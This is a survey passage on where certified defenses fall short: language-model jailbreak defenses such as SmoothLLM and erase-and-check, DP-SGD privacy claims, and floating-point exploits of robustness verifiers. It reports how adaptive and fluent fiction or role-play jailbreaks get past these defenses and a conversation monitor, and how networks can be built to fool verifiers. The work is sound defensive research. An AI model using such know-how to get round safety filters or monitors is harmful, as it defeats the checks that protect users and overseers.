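Here $\alpha$ is again the chance that the model refuses on a single altered copy. With 10 copies and a target of 95 percent, the condition requires an $\alpha$ of 0.89. Under the exact vote formula, 0.70 is enough, although Lin and colleagues call the bound tight. For a target of 99.9 percent, the condition requires an $\alpha$ of 1.09, which is impossible.

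A loose bound is harmless, since it errs on the safe side. The trouble is that the theorem assumes a high refusal rate and gives no way to establish one for an unknown attack. Lin and colleagues try to derive the rate from the share $q$ of the prompt that they alter, by writing

$$\alpha(q) \ge \alpha(0) + Lq$$

and calling $L$ a Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change, whereas this inequality requires the refusal rate to rise at some minimum speed. Nothing forces it to rise at all for a given attack, and they give no value for $L$.

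Their own tests show that the condition often fails. AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that combines several jailbreak strategies, succeeded 38 percent of the time against the best version of DR-Smoothing on both Vicuna and Qwen2.5. If all of those prompts had met the condition for a 95 percent defense success rate, only about 5 percent of the attacks should have succeeded.

DR-Smoothing is attractive as a heuristic because rewriting a harmless prompt does much less damage than deleting or garbling parts of it. On a test of following instructions, Vicuna scored 38.1 percent without a defense, 36.7 percent with DR-Smoothing, 19.8 percent with SmoothLLM and 19.3 percent with erase-and-check.

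### Attackers who know about the vote

Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM and found it no stronger than the ordinary one. Greedy Coordinate Gradient needs a gradient, which SmoothLLM lacks because it changes characters at random and counts votes. They therefore built a substitute that changes tokens instead of characters, averaged the error over several altered copies, and tested the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM.

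This is a reasonable first attempt, and better than relying on the missing gradient for protection. But the substitute alters only the suffix, whereas SmoothLLM also alters the request. Changing a character can also split one token into several, which the substitute never does. The test shows that one search method, already known to produce brittle suffixes, failed to find sturdier ones using this substitute.

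PAIR doesn't need a gradient, so Lin and colleagues could aim it at each complete defense. This table gives its success rate against each defense, first with prompts that PAIR had developed on the undefended model and then with prompts that it developed on the defended one:

| Defense | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 52%, then 60% | 6%, then 8% | 24%, then 28% | 34%, then 40% |
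| DR-Smoothing, best version | 20%, then 22% | 2%, then 2% | 10%, then 12% | 12%, then 16% |
| Erase-and-check | 6%, then 12% | 2%, then 2% | 6%, then 6% | 8%, then 10% |

Knowing the defense helped the attacker against SmoothLLM on all four models, though not by much. Larger increases may be possible, because PAIR was the only attack that Lin and colleagues adapted, and researchers have used stronger searches to defeat most of the dozen other language-model defenses they tested. On Vicuna, the attacker's success rate against SmoothLLM was above one half even before the attacker adapted.

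Results also differ between static tests. Robey and colleagues reported near-zero success for a random-search attack against SmoothLLM. Chao and colleagues, whose team included Robey, tested the attack that combines a handwritten template with a random search. It succeeded 68 percent of the time on one open model and never on another. On two commercial models, it succeeded 56 and 4 percent of the time. Part of the gap may come from the choice of settings. For their main comparison, Robey and colleagues tried five values of $q$ and six numbers of copies, then reported the best of the 30 combinations, whereas a defender has to choose the settings before an attack.

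The abstract of the 2023 *SmoothLLM* paper, as revised in 2024, claims state-of-the-art robustness. The 2025 journal version by Robey, Wong and colleagues claims "improved robustness" against the same four attacks, which fits the later measurements better. It still describes the defense as resistant to adaptive Greedy Coordinate Gradient attacks.

### Fluent attacks outside the theorems

Many jailbreaks have no suffix. Some present a harmful request as fiction, and others ask the model to play a character without scruples. Pratap and colleagues tested six defenses against prompts of this kind. Before looking at the results, they wrote an "assumption ledger" that lists the premise each defense depends on and the pattern they expected if that premise failed. The table condenses the ledger and adds the average attack success rate over six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

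| Defense | Premise | Expected pattern if the premise fails | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 13.33% |
| SmoothLLM | The attack sits in a suffix and breaks when characters change | Results follow the undefended model | 15.17% |
| Erase-and-check | The attack is a block of text at the end | Deleting more text makes no difference | 13.16% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hiding some words and refilling them removes the attack | The refilled text restores the attack | 10.66% |
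| Semantic Smoothing | Rewriting breaks the attack but keeps the meaning | The attack survives rewriting | 16.00% |
| Perplexity filter | Attacks are statistically unusual text | Almost no detections | 11.53% |
| Sequential monitor | Signs of harm build up during a conversation | Few or late alarms | 42.10% |

The first six rows come from 100 single prompts per model. The last row comes from 6,000 four-turn conversations, in which the monitor raised an alarm for only 12 percent of successful jailbreaks. Pratap and colleagues didn't run these conversations without the monitor, so the 42.10 percent in the last row can't be compared with the 13.33 percent in the first.

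These results are consistent with the theorems. SmoothLLM's theorem applies only when $k$, the number of character changes needed to break an attack, is no larger than the number SmoothLLM makes. A story keeps its meaning when 10 percent of its characters change, so its $k$ is too large. Erase-and-check's proof relies on a deletion that restores the original request. When the attacker has added nothing, the proof guarantees only that the procedure flags whatever the safety filter flags by itself. Pratap and colleagues deleted 10, 30 and 50 percent of each prompt from the end, and the success rate was 13.16 percent each time, as they had predicted in their ledger. Their audit shows that a certificate for suffixes gives little assurance about the jailbreaks that people share online.

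The averages can mislead because four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defense, so a defense could only leave the attack success rate on those models at zero or appear to raise it. Nearly all the information comes from Phi-4 and Granite 4.1, which together allowed 80 successful attacks out of 200 when undefended, 87 with SmoothLLM and 63 with erase-and-check. Erase-and-check's unchanged average combines a drop of 17 successes on these two models with a rise of 16 on the other four.

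DeepSeek-R1's rise from no successful attacks to 11 is odd, because erase-and-check, as Kumar and colleagues define it, can block a prompt but can't make a model answer one it would have refused. Either the models' answers vary from run to run or the audit's version of the procedure works differently. Both are reasons for caution about small differences elsewhere in the table, such as SmoothLLM's increase of 1.84 points, which is well within what chance would produce.

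The largest increase for a single model was on Phi-4, where SmoothLLM raised attack success from 24 to 38 percent. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random typing errors leave the story intact but disturb the wording the model had learned to refuse. The majority vote could also contribute, since a prompt that works on 70 percent of altered copies wins a 10-copy vote 85 percent of the time. The researchers report a $p$-value of about 0.03, but they did not correct for the 30 model-defense combinations they compared. The effect is plausible, but another team should repeat the test before anyone relies on it.

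An automated judge labeled the answers, and three people checked only a subset. The prompts came mostly from public sources, and nobody had adapted them to the defenses, so the success rates are not worst cases. Pratap and colleagues did not test how often most of the defenses block harmless prompts.

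## Quoting the guarantee of one program while running another

SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on an assumption about the attacker. Other guarantees don't, but developers quote them for a program that differs from the one in the proof. In private training, developers often build batches of data with a method that takes less computation than the one the proof assumes. In robustness certification, the proof often assumes exact arithmetic, but the computer rounds its results.

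### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

A trained model can reveal details of its training data, and differential privacy limits what it can reveal about any one record. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

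This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the bound on pixel changes. When $\varepsilon$ is small, training has almost the same distribution of outcomes with or without the record. The number $\delta$, often $10^{-5}$ or less, allows for rare exceptions.

Suppose an attacker inspects a model and guesses whether its training data included a certain person's record. If the attacker wrongly says "yes" for 0.1 percent of models trained without the record, an $\varepsilon$ of 3 means the attacker can say "yes" for at most about 2 percent of models trained with it. This limit holds for every attacker, including one who knows all the other records and sees every training step.

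The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random batch of training examples.
2. Compute each example's gradient and clip it, which means shortening it to a maximum length $C$ if it is longer.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$.
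4. Use the noisy sum to update the model.

Clipping limits the influence of any one example, and the noise hides most of what remains. Random batches strengthen the guarantee because the attacker doesn't know which steps used the example.

### Why shuffled batches reveal more

The usual analysis assumes Poisson subsampling, in which each example joins each batch independently with a fixed probability. Batch sizes then vary, which slows software built for fixed sizes. Drawing random examples from a dataset too large for memory is also slow. Most programs instead shuffle the data and cut it into equal batches. Martín Abadi and colleagues, who introduced DP-SGD in 2016, wrote that they did this for efficiency but assumed independent draws "for ease of analysis." Many developers have since done the same.

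Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, showed how much the difference between shuffling and Poisson subsampling can matter. Suppose the target record adds 1 to its batch's sum and every other record subtracts 1. With shuffled batches of 100, every batch without the target sums to −100, and the batch with it sums to −98. If a blank replaces the target, that batch sums to −99. Either way, the batch stands out, so the other records help the attacker find it through the noise. Under Poisson subsampling, the other records join a batch independently of the target, so the attacker can't use them to locate it.

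For one pass through the data in 10,000 batches, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, $\varepsilon$ is below 1.96 for Poisson subsampling and above 10.99 for shuffling. Keeping the data in a fixed order gives 10.997. Shuffling therefore adds almost no protection in this setting, although developers would report the Poisson figure. These are proved bounds on a simplified version of DP-SGD, so they do not depend on the strength of any particular attack. At a sufficiently large $\varepsilon$, however, shuffling has the smaller $\delta$, and the Poisson figure is too pessimistic.

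### Claimed and measured privacy

A privacy audit tests a claimed $\varepsilon$ by experiment. The auditor runs the training procedure many times, with and without a target record, and tries to tell from the results whether the record was included. The auditor's error rates give a lower bound on the true $\varepsilon$, just as a successful attack on a classifier gives an upper bound on its robustness.

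In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) audited 101 combinations of settings from two well-known projects, one on image classifiers and one on language models, and found substantial gaps in two thirds of the combinations. The table shows the largest gap for each dataset.

| Dataset | Noise level $\sigma$ | Claimed $\varepsilon$ | Measured $\varepsilon$, at least |
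|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small pictures | 3.00 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365, photographs of places | 1.00 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2, film reviews | 0.79 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI, questions and answers | 0.87 | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| Persona-Chat, conversations | 0.82 | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| MNLI, pairs of sentences | 0.73 | 3.00 | 12.73 |

Because $\varepsilon$ is an exponent, the change from 3.00 to 12.73 raises the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ from about 20 to about 340,000. In the guessing example, the 2 percent limit no longer applies, and the attacker could be right every time the record is present.

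These figures describe the worst case that the definition allows. Annamalai and colleagues ran the batching and noise with the published models' settings and let the attacker choose every gradient, without retraining the models. They also trained real networks on pictures of clothing, with a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 1.0 and batches of 100. An attacker who supplied the target's gradient and one gradient in each of the other batches could show an $\varepsilon$ of at least 3.46. With batches of 1,000, the measured value was 0.96, consistent with the claim. An attacker who supplied only the target's gradient never showed an $\varepsilon$ above the claimed value.

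The audit shows that the claimed guarantee is false, because differential privacy has to hold for the worst dataset and the best-informed attacker. The published models may still leak no more about real people than their designers claimed.

Some programs shuffle even less thoroughly, mixing records only within a small buffer when a dataset is too large for memory. In one test with a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, full shuffling gave a measured value of 0.09, but shuffling 10,000 records 1,000 at a time gave 0.29. Other programs cut the data into batches first and then shuffle the batches, so the same records always stay together. This raised the measured value to 1.00. Annamalai and colleagues found 290 public code files that batch first and about 10,800 that shuffle first. Those files were for ordinary training, but developers often build private training on top of such code.

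### Correct guarantees and their cost

A developer who wants to keep shuffling can report the guarantee for a fixed order, because shuffling never makes privacy worse. However, this requires much more noise. In the example with 10,000 batches, reaching an $\varepsilon$ of 1.96 with the fixed-order formula takes a noise level of about 2.3 instead of 0.5.

The alternative is to make Poisson subsampling fast enough to use. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, give every batch the same maximum size $B$. The program fills smaller batches with dummy examples that have no effect and drops some examples from larger ones. For large datasets, many computers share the work of choosing each example's batches and grouping the examples by batch.

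Dropping examples departs slightly from the Poisson procedure, but the proof accounts for it. Over $T$ steps, it adds at most

$$T\,(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\Pr[\text{batch size} > B]$$

to $\delta$. With an average batch of 65,536, an $\varepsilon$ of 5 and 3,000 steps, setting $B$ just 4 percent above the average adds less than $10^{-17}$.

Chua and colleagues tested this by training models to predict clicks on a dataset of about 46 million online advertisements. At the same noise level, Poisson sampling and shuffling gave about the same accuracy. When they added enough noise to the shuffled version to meet the stated $\varepsilon$ under even an optimistic estimate of its true privacy, it did worse than the Poisson version at small values of $\varepsilon$ and slightly better at large ones. The Poisson version needs extra data processing and some computation on dummy examples. It also leaves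 out some examples by chance, about 37 percent in a run equivalent to one pass through the data and 0.7 percent in a run equivalent to five. Leaving them out reduced accuracy in training without noise but made little difference in private training.

Newer schemes assign each example to a randomly chosen batch in every pass, so the program uses all the data. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) describes proven upper bounds on the privacy loss of such schemes. But people still commonly implement DP-SGD with shuffling, which is why *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) focuses on it.

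### Rounding errors inside certified regions

Computers round numbers because floating point keeps only about 7 significant digits in the common 32-bit format and 16 in the 64-bit format. The rounding errors depend on the format and the order of the operations.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to contradict a verifier that its designers considered sound and complete. They darkened a test image until the verifier could only just certify it as robust, then used the verifier to find the allowed change that came closest to altering the label. Further random adjustments of about 0.0000002 per pixel sometimes altered the label in the real program. They tried 64 images on five standard implementations of the same network operation and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast method that had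 the largest rounding errors of the five, accounted for 32 of the successes.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked unaltered images. Their search moves straight toward the boundary between two labels, stops at the certified radius, and tries nearby floating-point values. For an ordinary network trained on handwritten digits, they first found an adversarial example for each image, then tested whether a verifier would certify a radius equal to the size of the adversarial change. The verifier wrongly certified that radius for 1,531 of 9,671 images, or 16 percent.

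That percentage overstates the practical danger, because Jin and colleagues chose radii where a tiny error would matter. They also measured the size of each change in ordinary floating point, which can round it down. For simple linear classifiers on the same digits, success rates reached 23 percent with this method. When they required the exact size to be within the radius, the highest rate was 0.16 percent. In one of their examples, the radius was wrong only in the 13th decimal place.

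No fixed safety margin is large enough to correct every radius. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with very small weights and very large inputs for which the error in the radius reached about 1,000. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that must contain the true value. The lower end of the final range is a safe radius to report. In their tests on random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate from up to 50 percent to zero.

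### A large error in randomized smoothing

Rounding can also produce a radius that is far too large. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a one-line classifier that subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back, and returns 1 if the result equals the input exactly. In exact arithmetic, the output would always be 1. In floating point, it is 1 for almost every noisy copy of 210/255 but for only 46 percent of noisy copies of 0. Standard smoothing certifies an output of 1 within 1.26 of 210/255, yet the smoothed classifier returns 0 at the point 0, which is 0.82 away.

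The smoothing theorem relies on overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby images. Floating-point rounding leaves traces in the last digits that can show which image the noise was added to, so the copies may hardly overlap. Ilya Mironov showed a similar problem in differential privacy in 2012, where the last digits of a noisy result can reveal information that the noise should hide.

Voráček and Hein repaired smoothing by rounding each noisy pixel to a whole step on the 0-to-255 scale, extended at both ends to fit the noise. Their program draws these rounded values directly from random integers, using probabilities calculated to high precision. Noisy copies of different images then share the same possible values, and the theorem applies to a classifier that rounds its input first. Rounding inside the network doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because the theorem holds for any classifier.

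The repair adds little time to certifying images if the program reuses the same noise for all of them. Certifying a CIFAR-10 picture then took 9.87 seconds, compared with 9.82 without the repair and 31.70 with the repair and new noise for each picture. Reuse doesn't change the failure probability for each picture, but failures on different pictures may occur together. Rounding had barely affected the results for an ordinary network that nobody had designed to exploit it. At a noise level of 0.25, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 60.0 percent with the repair and 60.2 percent without it.

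Voráček and Hein constructed a classifier with 100 percent certified accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 3, even though each picture had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company could use this method to deceive a certification agency that tests on known pictures.

### Networks that change with the hardware

Szász and colleagues built their networks that give wrong labels on particular machines by adding a few units to a digit classifier. These units calculate $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ or a similar sum, which equals 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The result determines whether the network labels images correctly. One version was right on 98.11 percent of test images in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another depended on the order of addition, and on the same graphics processor and software, its accuracy was 0.11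 percent when it processed one image at a time and 98.11 percent when it processed ten.

None of the tested verifiers detected the networks whose behavior depended on numerical precision. More exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the deployed network would still round. The danger is mainly from untrustworthy suppliers, since weights this precisely arranged are unlikely to arise by accident.

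Quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer digits to save memory and time, makes much larger changes. Suppose a classifier answers A when $0.54x_1 - 0.46x_2$ is positive and B when it is negative. At the point (1, 1.1) the value is 0.034, so the answer is A, with a certified radius of about 0.048. Rounding both weights to 0.5 changes the value to −0.05, so the answer becomes B even without an attack. The developer therefore has to certify the quantized network separately.

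Quantization can also make certification more reliable, because integer arithmetic is exact if the numbers stay within range. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a network's values to multiples of fixed steps that are large compared with any rounding error. Rounding each result to the nearest multiple then removes the error, so the verifier and the deployed program compute the same values. Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied robust training and verification much less for such networks than for ordinary ones.

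### Checking that the programs match

In each of these cases, as with noise chosen separately for each image, comparing the program in the proof with the one that runs was enough to reveal the problem, and nobody had to refute a theorem. Reading the code is often the easiest way to make this comparison. The paper for the language-model project in the privacy audit did not mention shuffling, but Annamalai and colleagues found that the project's code used a standard data loader that shuffles.

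A test can also show that a program differs from the one its guarantee covers before it can show that the guarantee fails. In one experiment, results from 1,000 trained models were enough to show that a program had not used Poisson subsampling, but it took 10,000 to show that the program exceeded its claimed $\varepsilon$.

Matching results do not prove that two programs are the same. One network that Szász and colleagues altered kept its 98.11 percent accuracy in all eight combinations of hardware, software and batch size they tried, but it would still fail with a different order of addition. A verifier can rule out such failures if the deployed program always uses the same precision, rounding rules and order of operations, and the verifier follows them exactly. Many programs on graphics processors do not fix the order, and Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound for those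 programs.

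## Shortcuts that keep the guarantee

A shortcut preserves the guarantee if a sound procedure checks its result. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are right, even if someone guessed them. Developers of certified defenses can likewise use heuristics to train a network or decide how much computation to use on an image, as long as the final check is sound.

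### Training a network that a verifier can handle

Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes a box of possible inputs through a network. If a layer multiplies its inputs by weights $W$ and adds $b$, a box with center $x$ and radius $\delta$ becomes a box with center $Wx+b$ and radius $|W|\delta$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights.

In a small example, an image has two pixel values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both 0.5, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.2. Two neurons compute $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$, and the network outputs A if $h_1 - h_2$ is positive.

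| Quantity | Center | Radius | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| $h_1$ | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| $h_2$ | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| $h_1-h_2$ | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 to 1.5 |

The last range includes negative numbers, so IBP can't certify the answer. The answer is still robust, because $h_1-h_2$ equals $x_1$ here and never falls below 0.3. The boxes don't record that both neurons depend on the same pixels.

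Certified training adjusts a network's weights so that a verifier can prove more about it. The simplest version trains on the worst value in the final box, which is a sound bound on the loss. But Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found in *Certified Training* that most layers with weights enlarge a box by a factor of 10 to 100. Training has to counteract this growth, which makes the network less accurate.

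Their method, SABR, uses a smaller box:

1. Run an attack to find the allowed change with the highest loss.
2. Place a small box around that point, moving it if necessary to keep it inside the allowed region.
3. Push the small box through the network and train on the resulting loss.

In the two-neuron example, the attack lowers $x_1$ to 0.3. A box with a quarter of the original radius, centered on $x_1 = 0.35$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, gives a range of 0.10 to 0.60 for $h_1-h_2$. The lower end is now much closer to the true minimum of 0.3. But the small box covers only a sixteenth of the allowed changes, so this calculation certifies nothing. In another network, the worst change might lie outside the small box.

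Müller and colleagues therefore check the finished network with a separate verifier, MN-BaB, which covers the whole allowed region. It tracks how units depend on each other, and if its bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into cases where a particular unit is on or off. An image counts as uncertified if the verifier runs out of time.

The number of cases can double with every split, so training has to leave few units undecided. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, a box calculation left 65.5 percent of units undecided in an adversarially trained network, 3.7 percent in one trained with SABR and 1.2 percent in one trained with full-size boxes.

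### What the smaller boxes achieve

*CTBENCH* compares training methods using the same network design and verifier, with careful tuning for each. These are its results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. MTL-IBP, a later method, trains on a weighted average of the loss under attack and the loss from the full-size box.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0% |
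| Full-size boxes (IBP) | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |

The "about 0" is based on only ten images, and the verifier could not certify any of them in 1,000 seconds. For larger changes of up to 8/255, using MTL-IBP instead of full-size boxes raised accuracy on unaltered images from 48.51 to 54.28 percent, but raised certified accuracy only from 35.28 to 35.41 percent.

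Newer methods also use an adversarially trained network as a teacher. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trains a second network, the student, to imitate the teacher's internal features while keeping its boxes small. At 2/255, the students averaged 81.59 percent accuracy on unaltered images and 64.43 percent certified accuracy. One teacher kept 73.26 percent accuracy under attack, but the verifier could certify only 1.2 percent of 500 images. That teacher's student reached 64.4 percent certified accuracy on the same images, and its certificates are valid even though the verifier could certify little about the teacher. Melis and colleagues have the student imitate the teacher's class probabilities instead, which raised certified accuracy by up to 5.40 percentage points over imitating features in a common setup.

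These methods still lose accuracy on unaltered images, and they need a powerful verifier. When Müller and colleagues shrank the training boxes, the share of images IBP could certify fell quickly, while the share MN-BaB could certify rose at first. De Palma allows up to 600 seconds per image, so checking 10,000 images on one machine could take up to 69 days. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes complete verification as a major bottleneck for certified training, since a better network has limited practical value if nobody can finish the proof.

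### The paradox of certified training

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested whether tighter bounds train better networks. They compared several relaxations, the approximations that verifiers use for each unit. They measured the tightness of each relaxation by how much it could certify on an ordinary network for handwritten digits, then used it to train a new network.

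| Relaxation | Tightness score | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The loosest relaxation trained the best network. Jovanović and colleagues proved that a strictly tighter relaxation could never do worse if training always found the best possible weights, so the tighter relaxations must have done worse because training did not find those weights.

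They attribute it partly to jumps in the loss. CROWN, for example, bounds a ReLU unit's output from below with a straight line. If the unit's input ranges from −1.01 to 1, the line is the constant zero. If the input ranges from −0.99 to 1, the line is the input itself, which can be as low as −0.99. A tiny change in the weights can switch between the two, and the gradient doesn't reflect the jump. Other tight relaxations have a continuous loss that depends on the weights in complicated ways, which also makes training difficult.

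*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) tries to remove these obstacles by smoothing the loss. *CTBENCH* still describes boxes as the most effective approximation for training, but its results are less one-sided than those in the table above. A method that combines boxes with tighter bounds at the last layer certified more images than plain boxes at 2/255 (57.11 versus 55.99 percent) but fewer at 8/255 (32.59 versus 35.28 percent).

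### Sampling in stages

Randomized smoothing usually certifies an image with 100,000 noisy copies, but many images need far fewer. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, fix the radius in advance and sample in stages. In one of their examples, the noise level and the desired radius are both 0.25, so the leading answer $A$ must have a true vote share of at least 84.1 percent. After choosing $A$ from a separate small batch, the program proceeds as follows:

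| Stage | New noisy copies | Abstain if $A$ has fewer than | Certify if $A$ has at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 795 votes | 880 votes |
| 2 | 10,000 | 8,270 votes | 8,538 votes |
| 3 | 125,000 | 105,607 votes | 105,607 votes |

If the vote falls between the two limits, the program moves on to the next stage.

Each of the three stages can certify an image wrongly. To keep the total error probability at 0.1 percent, Horváth and colleagues allow each stage only a third of that. This stricter limit would slightly reduce the largest radius the method can certify, so they compensate by using more than 100,000 copies in the last stage.

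At a radius of 0.25, this method with four stages reduced the average number of copies by a factor of up to 34 for a single network and 55 for an ensemble, which averages the scores of ten networks. At 0.75, the reduction was only about fivefold, because small batches can't certify such a large radius. Even if all 1,000 copies in the second stage agree, the certified radius is only 0.60.

The user learns only whether the image is robust at the chosen radius, even if it is robust at a much larger one. The program may also stop early on an image it could have certified, though the designer limits how often this happens.

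Horváth and colleagues also save computation in the ensemble by skipping the last five networks when the first five agree on a noisy copy. The smoothing theorem holds for any underlying classifier, including an ensemble with this rule. The deployed system must use the same rule, since the certificate does not cover an ensemble that always runs all ten networks.

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) removes the fixed stages. Its method updates the confidence bounds after every copy and keeps the chance that they are ever wrong below 0.1 percent, so the program can stop at any time.

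One version works like a betting game. For each possible vote share $p$, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets on whether the next copy will receive the answer $A$, at odds that would be fair if $p$ were the true share. If $p$ is the true share, the gambler has at most a 0.1 percent chance of ever reaching 1,000 dollars, so the program rules out $p$ if that happens. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, this method needed 531 copies on average to decide whether an image was robust, compared with 1,976 for Horváth and colleagues' stages. Images close to the limit can still take a very large number of copies.

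### A sample size for each image

*Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2022) lets the user decide how much of the radius to give up. A pilot batch of 1,000 copies gives a rough range for the vote share. The program then looks up the smallest batch that should keep the radius within, say, 0.05 of what 100,000 copies would produce.

The method uses fewer noisy copies for images with close votes and more for images with nearly unanimous votes. On 500 ImageNet images at a noise level of 1.0, it cut certification time from 962 to 250 minutes. Using the same smaller batch of copies for every image took equally long but gave an average radius of 0.917, compared with 0.958 for the method. At a radius of 3.5, the method certified 13.4 percent of images, while the uniform batch certified none. At a radius of 0.5, the method certified slightly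 fewer images than the uniform batch, 36.8 percent compared with 37.2 percent.

The published algorithm has a flaw in its error calculation. It counts the pilot copies again in the final vote after using them to set the batch size, and it picks the leading answer from the same votes that it uses for the bound. The standard confidence bound assumes that the program fixes both choices before it draws the copies. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the lost radius, but not that the error probability stays at 0.1 percent under this reuse. The effect is probably small, and the program can easily remove it by choosing the answer and batch size from the pilot, then drawing a new batch for the bound. This adds at most 1,000 copies per image, about 4 percent of the average in the ImageNet test.

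### Reusing a certificate after a small change

Developers often change a network slightly after certifying it, for example by quantizing its weights. Voráček mentions a method by Ugare and colleagues (2024) that certifies an auxiliary network and transfers the certificates to the original one.

Simple arithmetic shows how a transfer between smoothed classifiers can be sound. If the old network answers $A$ on at least a share $p_A$ of noisy copies, and the two networks disagree on at most a share $d$, then the new network answers $A$ on at least $p_A - d$. The smoothing theorem then gives the new network a radius of

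$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A - d).$$

Suppose the noise level is 0.5 and the old certificate established a $p_A$ of at least 0.99, which gives a radius of 1.16. The developer runs the new network on 1,000 of the old noisy copies and finds no disagreement with the stored answers. This shows that $d$ is below 0.76 percent, with an error probability of 0.05 percent, and the new radius is 1.05. Certifying the new network from scratch with 1,000 copies, of which 990 receive the answer $A$, would give a radius of about 0.99. The total error probability of the transferred certificate is the sum of the error probabilities of the bounds on $p_A$ and $d$.

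The developer has to measure disagreement only around the original image, because the theorem takes care of the attacked ones.

### Two questions to ask about a shortcut

The test for any other shortcut is whether the final check covers every attack in the threat model and applies to the deployed program. SABR passes if the verifier checks the full region around each image, but fails if a developer quotes the bound from the small box used in training. If the developer deploys a quantized version of a network, a certificate for the original fails the test because it doesn't apply to the deployed program.

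The same test suggests that the faster versions of erase-and-check are safe to use as a first step. A system could run RandEC, block the prompt if the filter flags any version of the prompt it checks, and otherwise run the remaining checks before accepting it. If the filter always gives the same answer for the same input, this labels every prompt exactly as the complete procedure does. It saves time on harmful prompts, but a safe prompt still needs all 21 checks in suffix mode with an erase length of 20. GreedyEC could also run first without weakening the guarantee, but its false alarms would add to those of the complete procedure.

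## How to report a guarantee that has been relaxed

A developer could truthfully say that RandEC detects more than 90 percent of attacks, based on a test, or that it may miss 70 percent of them, based on a proof. A buyer who hears only one figure will misjudge the defense, so the developer should publish both and explain where each comes from.

### What to state

| Item | What the developer should state |
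|---|---|
| Program | The exact version that runs, with its settings, source of randomness and number format |
| Attacks covered | The changes that the proof allows for, and common attacks that it leaves out |
| Premises | Each condition of the theorem, and whether someone proved, measured or assumed it |
| Failure probability | How often the guarantee may be false, and whether the figure applies to each input or to an average |
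| Worst-case floor | The lowest success rate that the proof still supports, even if it is zero |
| Static tests | The result for each existing attack, with the number of trials |
| Adaptive tests | The result for each attack on the complete defense, with the attacker's knowledge and effort, or the fact that nobody has run one |

The first row alone would have exposed the mismatched privacy claims, where developers quoted a figure for Poisson subsampling but shuffled their data. The third row is similar to the assumption ledger that Pratap and colleagues drew up for jailbreak defenses. They tested the assumptions with jailbreaks that nobody had adapted to the defenses. Such tests can't prove an assumption, but Pratap and colleagues argue that they can refute one, since an assumption that fails against ordinary attacks won't hold against better ones.

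Test results should include a measure of the attacker's effort, such as the number of attempts, because attackers can try more than once. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that jailbreak studies are hard to compare because they differ in their assumptions about the attacker, their query budgets and their selection criteria. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 54 percent in 15 attempts and 87 percent in 40. Studies of the same defense could therefore report 5, 54 or 87 percent, depending on how many attempts they allow.

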